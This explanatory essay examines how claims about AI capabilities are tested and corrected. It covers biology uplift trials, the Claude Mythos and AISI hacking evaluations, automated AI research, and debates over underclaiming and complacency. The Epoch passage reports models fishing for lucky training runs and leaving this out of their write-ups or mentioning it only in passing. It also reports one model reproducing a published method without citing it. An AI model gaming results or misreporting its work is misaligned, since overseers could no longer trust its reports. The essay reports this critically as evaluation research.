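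Puzzle scores can't do much to resolve whether a model has beliefs. Someone who thinks a belief is just a state that guides behavior in the right way may grant beliefs to a model that fails at eight disks, while someone who thinks belief requires consciousness wouldn't grant them even to a model that solves 20.

### Reliability still matters

The critics' best remaining point is that even a small error rate ruins a long task if nobody catches the mistakes, however well the system understands what to do. That is true whatever we mean by "reasoning". Pushkin and Abbé note that software changes, tool use, and translating proofs into computer-checked form can all fail this way even when the plan is obvious. Meyerson and colleagues chose a task that allows no errors because some safety-critical systems also allow none.

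Their million-move success shows how a model can complete a long task under favorable conditions. The task was already divided into tiny steps, the model had the position before each one, and errors were mostly unrelated. Few jobs in a hospital or a bank meet those conditions. When a model makes the same mistake every time, as o4-mini did on the hard steps, asking it again won't help.

Chan saw good judgment in Claude's refusal to work through hundreds of moves by hand. That seems fair for Opus 4, which openly declined. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response was worse because it explained that the list would be too long, then printed an incorrect one anyway in the requested format. A user who copied the list without reading the explanation would have had no warning that anything was wrong.

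## Checking claims about danger: biology, hacking and automated AI research

Overstating or understating a model's ability to help with biological weapons or network attacks does more harm than wrongly reporting that it can't solve the Tower of Hanoi. The earlier checks still apply, but testers can't settle the matter by asking volunteers to make a weapon. They use substitutes such as written plans, harmless laboratory work and simulated networks, and much of the argument is about how closely these match the real tasks.

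### Warnings about biology in 2023

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might fill the gaps in knowledge that keep most people from carrying out a large biological attack. This was a forecast about the models of 2025 and 2026, so no test of a 2023 model could refute it.

The evidence about the models available at the time was thin. In an exercise at MIT that year, Soice and colleagues had students without scientific training ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The answers were alarming, but no comparison group tried the same thing with a search engine, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in an interim version of *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, reporting that models could generate "concerning text" and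 leaving its practical effect to later research.

### Two trials with comparison groups

In January 2024, the US research institute RAND and OpenAI each published a trial of uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Both trials compared people using the internet and a language model with people using only the internet. Internet access is the right baseline because a would-be attacker already has a search engine.

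RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) describes how its teams of experts played terrorists and planned a hypothetical attack. In their final report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. Teams with a model produced slightly less viable plans than those without one, according to DailyAI, and no team produced a workable plan.

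OpenAI tested 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students individually, giving half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts used a research version that would answer risky questions. Graders marked the answers out of ten, and average accuracy with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) calls this "at most a mild uplift" and says it was too small to be conclusive.

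Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought even "mild uplift" might be too strong, because the participants only had to find information, not make anything. Other critics objected to a statistical correction and thought OpenAI had understated its result.

### "No significant effect" and "no effect"

By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. If a result misses this threshold, there may be no effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect one.

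Consider a trial with 25 people in each group, the size of OpenAI's. Suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of two points. (This is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic.) The standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is the typical size of the error due to luck, is then:

2 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57 points

The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction. Even if the two groups had the same average, the trial would be compatible with anything from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.1. If GPT-4 really added one point, a trial like this would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time.

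Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small effects even harder to detect. Ten independent comparisons at a 5% threshold carry a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so researchers commonly divide the threshold by ten. In the example above, this lowers the chance of detecting a real one-point gain to about 15%. The correction is normal practice where researchers worry mostly about false discoveries, but it makes missing a real danger more likely, which may be the worse mistake in a safety test.

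On the same assumptions, OpenAI would almost certainly have detected a three-point gain, so its results are decent evidence that GPT-4 did not turn students into experts. RAND's results are harder to interpret. Each team submits one plan, so a study of twelve teams has only twelve plans to compare, however many people work on them. And if every plan is unworkable with or without a model, the scores may not reflect a small improvement.

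A safety test is more useful if it reports how large an effect its data can't rule out, because an excellent trial and a very poor one can both find no significant uplift. A government could use a result such as "We found no significant uplift, and the data exclude a gain of more than two points."

### From written answers to laboratory work

By 2025, the results of written tests were much more worrying. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties.

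That summer a team ran a much more realistic trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. The main measure was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

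The trial doesn't establish that chatbots are no help to novices in the lab, because only nine people finished the whole sequence, far too few to reveal a modest difference. On one task, cell culture, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. The difference just missed statistical significance, but the people with models also needed less time and fewer attempts. Across all the tasks, the pooled estimate was that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about a quarter in a novice's chances to more than a doubling.

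Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. That makes sense if the hard part is physical skill, such as keeping equipment sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Novices may also not know what to ask a model, or notice when its answer is wrong. The researchers conclude that high scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much a model helps at the bench. So o3's virology score alone doesn't show that anyone can now make a virus.

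None of these trials covers every way AI might add to the danger. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues separate the risk that chatbots help with information and planning from the risk that specialized AI tools help design new biological material. They argue that assessing these risks requires both a sound account of how the harm would happen and a robust way to test it. A trial with novices and chatbots provides evidence about the first risk but almost none about the second.

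### What the companies did in the meantime

Companies acted without waiting for the laboratory trial. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices with such weapons. In June Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach the "High" risk level in its own safety framework. OpenAI then applied that classification to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out multi-step research. The classification meant OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices, as NTI's *Risky Business* explains.

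OpenAI said its measures were training models to handle risky biology questions safely, monitoring for misuse, enforcing its rules and tightening security. It had outside experts try to break these protections. It also wrote that it was unacceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened.

The novice trial doesn't show that these precautions were a mistake. "We cannot rule it out" is a statement about the evidence, and the trial's interval still includes a large uplift. But people can easily misread that wording as "OpenAI says its chatbot can make bioweapons", which OpenAI had not said.

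### The claims for Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a model can break into a simulated network without hurting anybody. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected companies and open-source developers, because it considered the model too good at finding and using security flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The oldest flaw it found was 27 years old, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

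The best comparison used flaws in Firefox that its developers had already fixed. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Finding flaws that nobody knew about also avoids contamination.

The cost figures need more care. Carlini and colleagues note that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight". They had run the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for just under $20,000, and couldn't have known in advance which run would succeed. (The other runs found several dozen lesser problems.)

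Most of the claims couldn't be checked because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this and published cryptographic hashes of several findings. A hash is a string of characters computed from a document that doesn't reveal the document's contents. When they later release the document, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. A match proves that they had the finding in April, but whether it is as serious as they say has to be checked separately.

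### The re-tests

The first re-test came within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and one fully recovered the subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Fort, who runs AISLE, a company with its own AI bug-hunting system, concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model.

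Fort was clear that these tests did not involve finding a flaw in a whole project, because he had first isolated the relevant code, which removes most of the search. A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the check with six models, three times each, and published the result as an update. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but recognized that the repaired code was safe in only six of 18, so their perfect detection rate is weak evidence that they can tell faulty code from safe code.

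Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file instead. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that none of them correctly found either flaw in eight attempts each. But the subtitle's claim that they failed "without extremely revealing hints" is stronger than the results support. When shown only the function with the FreeBSD flaw, all three leading models identified the problem every time. Pointing them to the function is a big hint, but it doesn't describe the flaw. Semgrep also didn't run Mythos on the same files, so the test can't show how far ahead Mythos was.

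Another security company, Vidoc, used a different set-up and got Opus 4.6 to reproduce the OpenBSD flaw in three runs out of three. The same model scored zero out of eight in Semgrep's whole-file test. Differences in elicitation can easily be as large as the disputed differences between models.

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports the results from AISLE and Vidoc but notes that neither disputes the model's overall performance. Both also leave open the possibility that Mythos is better at building exploits, which was the more alarming half of Anthropic's claim. The re-tests are good evidence that older models could do some of the analysis once somebody had narrowed the search, but they fall far short of supporting the article's headline.

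### Counting the flaws that held up

A second way to check the claims is to follow the flaws after Mythos reports them. As of April, outside experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic later published results for a larger group of 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. The 89% and 62.4% figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the later one is much less favorable to Mythos.

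Results varied widely between projects. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, wrote that Mythos had reported five problems in its code: three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one real security flaw. Other AI tools and many people had already searched that code, so there may have been little left to find. Firefox's developers, by contrast, attributed 271 of their April 2026 security fixes to Mythos. Citing only curl or only Firefox would be selective, as the "Sparks of AGI" team was in choosing its unicorn example.

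VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, looked at Anthropic's public ledger five months into the project. The ledger listed 202 fixed findings across 113 software projects, and an even larger number that were duplicates or had been withdrawn. VulnCheck saw this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's true-positive rate, by then 91.4%. The doubt is fair, but a duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first, and the number of fixes depends on how quickly volunteers can review and repair code. The 202 fixes are therefore a minimum for what Mythos found, though well below the thousands in the announcement.

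### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Mythos that April. It used The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, nobody was watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

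The institute then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy. It has no planted way in, and it follows many practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run.

| Network | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
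| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The second row comes from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The Zero Energy run counts come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That headline describes a single run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both costs are low for breaking into a company, but the median figures are fairer to quote.

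Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists others from AISI's technical report: no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion, one Windows protective feature was disabled for technical reasons, and the software was a few months behind on updates. The machines were still running automated protection.

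AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the result doesn't show that they would have got through that outer layer. But the mistake doesn't explain why the newer models succeeded, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time.

The models also worked without human help, and AISI notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering them could improve the results. Real companies have security staff, which Zero Energy did not, and this makes their networks harder to attack. But they also have weaknesses that Zero Energy lacked, such as old forgotten machines and employees who click on links.

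OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for hacking, the level that calls for the strongest precautions under its framework. By OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either develop working exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second ability, because AISI gave the models an objective and let them choose the method. It is much weaker evidence for the first, because it involved no real systems.

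Results from a test on real software and hardware were less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on challenges rated "hard" rose to 39%, from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any rated "elite". A reader who knows only that GPT-6 Astra beat the hardest network every time, or only that it solved none of the hardest challenges, will have a poor idea of what it can do.

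### AI systems doing AI research

The third danger, automated AI research, is less direct. If AI systems could do AI research without people, each generation might help build a stronger one faster than anyone could check it. Companies' own figures make this seem close, but some outside tests make it seem far off.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI also published a post on research acceleration that September. In a later post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Owen and Bye (2026) answered the question in their title, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*,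 with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

| Who measured | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its research and development work that Claude led under human supervision, as rated by its own models | 26% |
| OpenAI | Share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished unaided | 46% |
| Owen and Bye | Share of a new human method's improvement that a model could match with its own invention | 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2% for Claude Fable 5 |
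| Kirgis and colleagues | Whether agents could answer two unpublished research questions to the satisfaction of the original authors | Both answers rejected |

These results can all be true, because most research work is writing code, running experiments, watching for faults and similar jobs, and a model can do a lot of that without producing any good ideas. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), rejected the research their agents produced, even though the agents had done all the engineering.

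The company figures also imply a smaller overall speedup than they seem to. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would finish 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. That is valuable, but far from fully automated research. OpenAI's 46% success rate covers tasks that people chose to hand over, presumably because they thought an agent had a chance. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. At 46% per task, an agent would finish only about 2% of projects that need five such tasks in a row.

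The same agent could save a lot of time if a person checked each step, so the figures may be compatible with both a large speed-up for researchers and almost no progress toward replacing them.

Owen and Bye, who work with the research group Epoch AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a better way of training language models, giving each 3,000 hours on specialized chips. They then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't really help.

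Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until luck produced a good score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described these repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would have to check everything such a system reported, which removes some of the benefit of using it. Any measure of AI research that relies on the AI's reports about its own work could be misleading for the same reason.

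But this was a single task, and the standard was high. Epoch compared the models with a method that people had published because it worked. Most human researchers given the same chips and brief would presumably fall short of it too. The 15% figure shows that the models did not match one good human idea, but without a group of human researchers for comparison, we can't tell how the models compare with a typical researcher.

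### Access, safeguards and baselines

The first thing to establish about a danger claim is who has the system, because the danger depends on what that person can do with it. Before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, AISI tested a version with the safeguards off. This is the right way to find out what the model can do, or what someone who stole it could do, but it is a poor guide to what the public can do with the released product.

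Safeguards reduce the risk of misuse but don't eliminate it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its hacking safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate doesn't measure the share of attackers stopped, because an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one request past GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. Attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky, so the true figure could be much lower, or higher for a skilled attacker.

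The meaning of an uplift figure depends on the baseline. The 2024 biology trials compared a chatbot plus the internet with the internet alone. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, compared one AI with another. It randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 while they made a training program run faster. With Fable 5, people needed 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, and it measured the gain from using a newer model. A headline such as "AI makes researchers 1.8 times faster" would be wrong, because the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

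### How long a negative result lasts

RAND's Mouton warned in 2024 that the failure of the models he had tested did not mean later ones would fail too. Measurements of hacking ability give a rough idea of how quickly such a result goes out of date. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models were ahead of even that trend.

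If a task is some number of times too long for today's models, the trend predicts when they will catch up:

months until the result expires = doubling time × log₂(gap)

If a task is four times longer than models can handle, the length they can handle would have to double twice to reach it. A finding that they can't do the task would therefore last 16 months at eight months per doubling, or a little over nine months at 4.7 months per doubling. The trend may not continue, and some tasks are hard for reasons other than length, so these figures can guide when to repeat the test but can't predict the result. Biology has no comparable trend line, which is a good reason to repeat those trials whenever a much stronger model appears.

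AISI's own findings went out of date even faster. In April it couldn't tell whether the best model it had tested could attack a well-defended network. A later version of Mythos solved Cooling Tower, an industrial network that the April version had failed to complete. By December two other models had broken into a hardened company network on every attempt. AISI's April wording is still accurate because it described what the institute had tested. The claim "AI can't attack well-defended systems" would have fitted the same evidence but been badly out of date by the end of the year.

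Tests can go out of date, as results do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Epoch had this problem when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after it had designed its test but before the test was published. Both models showed signs of having memorized the paper with the human method. Astra got the highest score of any model, though lower than the human method's, by rebuilding part of that method without mentioning its source. Epoch will need a paper the newer models weren't trained on to find out whether they can invent something.

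## Judging whether repeated deflation breeds complacency

A finding that a model can't do something dangerous may hold for only a few months, but readers may believe it for years. Even if every deflationary follow-up is correct, people who read many of them could learn to discount all reports of progress, including the true ones.

Repeated deflation breeds complacency only if people see a correction, apply it to later models that it didn't cover, and prepare less as a result. Suppose that 30% of people see a correction, a third of those apply it to later models, and a third of those prepare less. That would be only about 3% of people, which could still matter a great deal if they include the officials who write the rules.

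### Bowman on underclaiming

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gives the most detailed version of the worry that repeated deflation breeds complacency. The paper, which appeared at a leading conference in 2022, is about natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language.

Much of Bowman's evidence concerns old results that researchers cite as current limits. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that a simple program could fool many leading systems, but not people, by adding misleading sentences to the passages in a reading test called SQuAD. Later systems did much better on the altered passages. The scores below measure how closely a system's answers match the correct ones, out of 100.

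| System | Year | Original test | Harder altered test | Easier altered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The shortfall on the harder altered test fell from 61 points to 31 in two years. But researchers kept citing Jia and Liang's 2017 result without mentioning which systems it covered. An award-winning 2020 paper used it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

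Bowman also randomly sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%, so the choice of model could reverse a paper's conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit suggests that researchers still test models well behind the best ones.

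Other examples involve adversarial test sets, which people build by writing questions until they find ones that a particular model gets wrong. If the test contains only those questions, the model scores zero, whether it normally answers 60% or 95% of questions correctly. Similar models will also do badly. Even a careful person could score zero on a test built this way, because some questions are matters of judgment and the test could consist of those where that person disagreed with the majority. Yet Bowman found a paper that cited results on such a test as evidence that language models ignore negation.

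He describes three kinds of harm. First, researchers waste time on problems that newer systems have already solved, and lose credibility with funders and reporters. Second, they become less persuasive about present-day harms. A company that can see its résumé-screening system working has little reason to trust researchers who insist the system doesn't understand language, and may then ignore their accurate warning that it is biased. Third, nobody can prepare properly for more capable systems without understanding clearly what current ones can do.

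Bowman mainly advises anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately applies the rule only to failures, because researchers usually check whether a new model can repeat an old success but seldom whether it repeats an old failure. He also asks reviewers to hold negative claims to the same standard as positive ones, and wants tools that make it easy to rerun old analyses on new models.

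*The Dangers of Underclaiming* is convincing about what researchers write but much less convincing about the consequences, because Bowman offers an argument for the three harms but doesn't measure them. He doesn't show, for example, that any company ignored a warning about bias because researchers had understated what its system could do.

### Ordinary reasons for understating results

Some early readers accepted Bowman's examples but doubted that the researchers involved were trying to fight hype. Academics in many fields, including fields with no hype to fight, make existing methods look bad because a weak baseline makes a new method look better and a paper needs an unsolved problem to justify it. Authors also copy citations without checking whether they still apply. A paper that says language systems can't do something and then presents a new one that can is unlikely to be an attempt to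 fight hype.

A 2021 paper introduced Delphi, a model for moral judgments, and reported that it scored 91% on a new dataset while GPT-3 scored 52%, about the level of chance. The abstract left out that GPT-3 reached roughly 84% with a better prompt and a few examples. The researchers understated GPT-3's performance in order to promote Delphi, and so overstated Delphi's advantage.

Bowman largely agreed with this reply. An earlier draft had said more about these motives, and he emphasized hype partly because it was a kinder explanation of the mistakes he was criticizing. If the reply is right, asking critics to go easier on AI companies would do little to reduce underclaiming. Reviewers would reduce it more by asking whether the older model had a fair prompt.

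### The case for continued correction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that GPT-4 had memorized contest problems, named their newsletter AI Snake Oil. The name refers to products that companies sell for jobs AI can't do, such as predicting which applicants will make good employees. An applicant whom such a product wrongly rejects is worse off now, whatever the next generation of models can do. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the promise of AGI "just over the horizon" distorts debates about AI's present effects on society.

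Marcus sees corrections as part of keeping the field honest. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he pointed out in *GPT-5 hot take* that the launch presentation had left out a test on which a rival model, Grok 4, did better. He thought this made the event look like marketing rather than science, but he also credited GPT-5 with "good progress on many fronts".

This view also implies that hype causes people to ignore later warnings. If companies announce a breakthrough every few months and most turn out to be smaller than claimed, people who use the products will notice without critics' help. Published corrections might even preserve some trust by showing that somebody is checking. Bowman accepts part of this, since he calls extreme skepticism "rational" when disappointment usually follows impressive scores.

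An experiment on false storm warnings would be weak evidence about how people respond to AI warnings, even if it found a large loss of trust. People know by morning whether a storm came, but a warning that a model could help someone make a weapon may never be visibly confirmed or refuted, so they have to decide whom to believe. The familiar comparison with the boy who cried wolf has the same weakness.

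Both sides would expect trust to fall after an inflated claim collapses. They disagree about whether the claim or the correction causes the fall, and simply comparing trust before and after can't separate the two effects.

### A slowdown that outlived its conditions

METR's trial of AI coding tools produced a deflationary number that people kept repeating after conditions had changed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task. When it was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

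The researchers measured the change in average completion time:

change = (time with AI / time without AI) − 1

AI made the programmers' work take 19% longer, so a task that would have taken an hour took about 71 minutes. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues cautioned that this result did not mean AI tools were useless in other settings, or that future models would fail to speed up the same people on the same projects.

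METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Experiment | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning participants | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new participants | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

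Both later estimates point to a speed-up, but neither rules out a small slowdown. The experiment also had a serious selection problem. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for a third of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks are the same length, AI cuts the total time by about 17%. But if the programmer submits only the tasks on which AI makes no difference, the experiment finds no effect. Because of this kind of selection, METR thinks programmers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but treats its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

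The old 19% figure continued to circulate. In July, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) still had a headline that translates roughly as "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review from August, describes the estimate for the original group as "essentially unchanged" in the follow-up. That estimate had gone from 19% more time to 18% less, so the reviewers seem to have missed the minus sign. In Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blogger who remembered the slowdown being "all over the place" writes that he had only just found the February update.

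Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, responded to posts that exaggerated the update by presenting it as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which METR had not claimed.

Better evidence now suggests that AI speeds up the writing of code, but that companies don't get the full benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies and found that AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity. With agents, however, other programmers took longer to review the code and asked for more changes, which limited the increase in finished software. The belief that AI slows programmers down is therefore a bad reason to dismiss reports that it is speeding up AI research, and the review bottleneck is a better reason to be cautious about them.

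The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened is a separate finding that newer tools don't refute. It is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much time AI saves them.

### The public is worried

The polls of 2026 show little sign that corrections have made the public complacent. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October, 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

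The survival question is more informative here. People can want AI to slow down because they dislike data centers or fear for their jobs, but it makes little sense to worry that AI will threaten human survival while believing it will never be capable of much.

These polls are strong evidence against widespread complacency, but they can't show that corrections have no effect. Concern might have been higher without the corrections, and many of the people polled may never have seen one. Telling a pollster you are concerned also takes less effort than calling a representative or changing how you vote.

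### Experts have erred in both directions

Complacent experts would tend to underestimate what AI will do, and some experts have. Timothy Gowers's November 2025 judgment about mathematics was out of date within six months, and AISI had to shorten its estimate of the doubling time for hacking ability.

Outside experts erred in the opposite direction when Becker and colleagues described METR's first trial to them and asked them to forecast the result. Economists predicted that AI would cut completion time by 39% and machine learning experts predicted 38%, but completion time rose by 19%. By mid-2025 experts had seen plenty of deflationary studies, and they still expected far too much from AI. Perhaps they overestimate how much AI helps with ordinary work and underestimate how soon it will manage exceptional work, but a handful of forecasts isn't enough to establish that.

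None of these records shows whether an earlier correction influenced the forecast. A METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers comes closer. Respondents estimated how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR employees, who presumably know the slowdown result best, reported the smallest gains of any group.

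METR offers several explanations. Its staff may have learned from the earlier study not to trust their impressions, which would make their answers more accurate. They may also be giving an old result too much weight, which is the problem Bowman describes. Or they may do different work. METR weakly favors the first explanation, but nobody can distinguish better calibration from overcorrection without knowing how much AI actually helped the staff.

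### Policymakers and GPT-5

The strongest case for complacency comes from Washington in August 2025. Days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, posted that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". According to *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025), he argued that the leading models were clustering around similar scores instead of one pulling ahead, that they still needed people to guide and check them, and that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

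Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, published that month, warned that the reaction might give people like Sacks "a false sense of security". It argued that OpenAI had given a refinement the name people expected for a much bigger model, so the lack of a leap did not mean progress was slowing. GPT-5 was on the existing trend in METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete.

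Sacks's inference was weak. Several companies can reach similar scores while all of them improve quickly, and the absence of a runaway AI in 2025 is poor evidence about systems that can do much more of their own research. But he didn't deny that AI was improving. His post, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), mentions "strong improvement".

The episode is less useful as evidence about corrections. Much of the disappointment was with the product rather than its abilities. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that users disliked the model's colder personality so much that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o. The administration's views also predated GPT-5. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety testing on the first day of his second term, and Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing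 about safety" in a Paris speech in February 2025. GPT-5's reception may have made officials more confident, but it can't have caused a policy they had adopted months earlier.

Not everyone who was disappointed wanted less regulation, either. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, a columnist wrote that Congress should treat AI hype like any other claim that can move markets. The columnist added that if OpenAI really was close to AGI, its chaotic launch was even more alarming.

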